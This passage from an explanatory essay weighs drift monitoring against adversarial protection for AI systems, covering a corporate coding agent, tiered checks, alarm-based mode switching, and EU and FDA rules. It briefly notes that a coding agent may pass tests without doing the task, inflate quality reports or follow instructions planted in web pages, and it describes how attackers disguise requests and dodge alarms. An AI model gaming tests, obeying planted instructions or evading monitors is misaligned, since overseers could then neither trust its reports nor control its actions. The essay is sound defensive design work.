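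**A coding agent inside a company.** Each assumption is partly warranted here. The employees who use the agent mostly want it to work, but it may read a web page or code package containing instructions planted by an outsider. It may also have learned in training to pass tests without doing the task. Its ordinary edits are easy to undo, and tests and code review provide labels within hours or days. Deleting a customer database or sending out a password is much harder to undo.

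The company can apply the rule separately to each kind of action. Suppose strict checks on ordinary edits cost 2 and prevent a loss of 5 if there is an opponent. The threshold is 40%, so drift monitoring is probably enough. If strict checks on passwords, payments and deletions cost 0.5 and prevent a loss of 500, the threshold is 0.1%, so the company should require approval for these actions, whatever reason the agent gives. It should also keep some tests hidden from the agent, because an agent that learns to pass the visible ones could make an ordinary quality report look better than it should.

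### Mixed designs

The coding agent example suggests a tiered design, with drift monitoring everywhere and adversarial protection only for a few severe harms, which can cost much less than protecting everything. In the first example, protecting all traffic costs 2 and prevents a loss of 80. Suppose the severe harms involve only 2% of the traffic but make up 72 of the 80. If cost is proportional to traffic, protecting that 2% costs 0.04, so it is worthwhile when the chance of an opponent is above 0.04/72, or about 1 in 1,800. Protecting the rest costs 1.96 and prevents a loss of 8, so it is worthwhile only if that chance is above about 25%.

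An attacker will try to keep their requests out of the strict tier, so the step that sorts cases into tiers also needs adversarial protection. A request about a pathogen might be worded as a question about brewing, or split into ten harmless-looking parts. Sorting is easier when it depends on something the attacker can't disguise. For example, an agent needs a particular permission to make a payment, whatever its instructions say, so the company can attach the strict checks to that permission.

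The tiers should also behave differently when their monitors fail. An electronic lock that opens in a power cut lets people escape from a fire, but a burglar can also get in by cutting the power. If the monitor for ordinary edits fails, the company can let the agent carry on and review its work later. Payments should stop if their monitor fails, since an attacker may have caused the failure.

An operator could also run the cheaper drift design most of the time and switch to the adversarial design after an alarm. If false alarms keep the adversarial design running for 5% of the year, they cost the operator 0.1. An opponent who sets off the alarm does damage of 10 before the switch and 20 afterwards, and adding the operator's cost C brings the total to 32. An opponent who avoids the alarm does the full 100 in damage.

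| Design | Average loss if the chance of an opponent is 1% | Average loss if it is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Drift only | 1.0 | 10 |
| Adversarial throughout | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Switching, if the alarm catches 90% of opponents | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Switching, if it catches 10% | 1.0 | 9.4 |

With a good alarm, switching is the best choice at 1% and about as good as constant protection at 10%. With a poor alarm, switching is hardly better than having no adversarial protection. But the alarm is itself a drift monitor, and an adaptive opponent has a strong incentive to avoid triggering it. An operator who measured the 90% on past attacks could find that it drops to 10% once attackers learn what triggers the alarm.

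An opponent who avoids the alarm may have to attack less often, which would keep the damage below 100. This helps against someone who needs many successes, such as a spammer, but not against someone who needs only one. The opponent could also set off the alarm deliberately, so that the strict mode inconveniences everyone else, or wait until the operator returns to normal mode before attacking again. Random checks in both modes make waiting less useful.

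Switching therefore suits harms that build up slowly, while severe harms need constant protection. Methods that give guarantees for both random and adversarial data don't remove this need, because most of them limit only an average.

### What current rules assume

The EU's AI Act requires protection against both adversaries and drift in systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to withstand errors, faults and outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses, while Article 72 requires providers to keep collecting and analyzing data on how they perform in use. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays Article 15 until December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 72 isn't delayed and has applied to AI in many of those products since August 2, 2026, according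 to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*. In the United States, the FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked how hospitals and manufacturers detect and manage "performance drift" in medical AI. It attributes drift to changes in factors such as clinical practice, patient demographics and data inputs, and doesn't mention attackers, whom the agency deals with in separate cybersecurity rules. The FDA stated that the request was neither draft nor final guidance.
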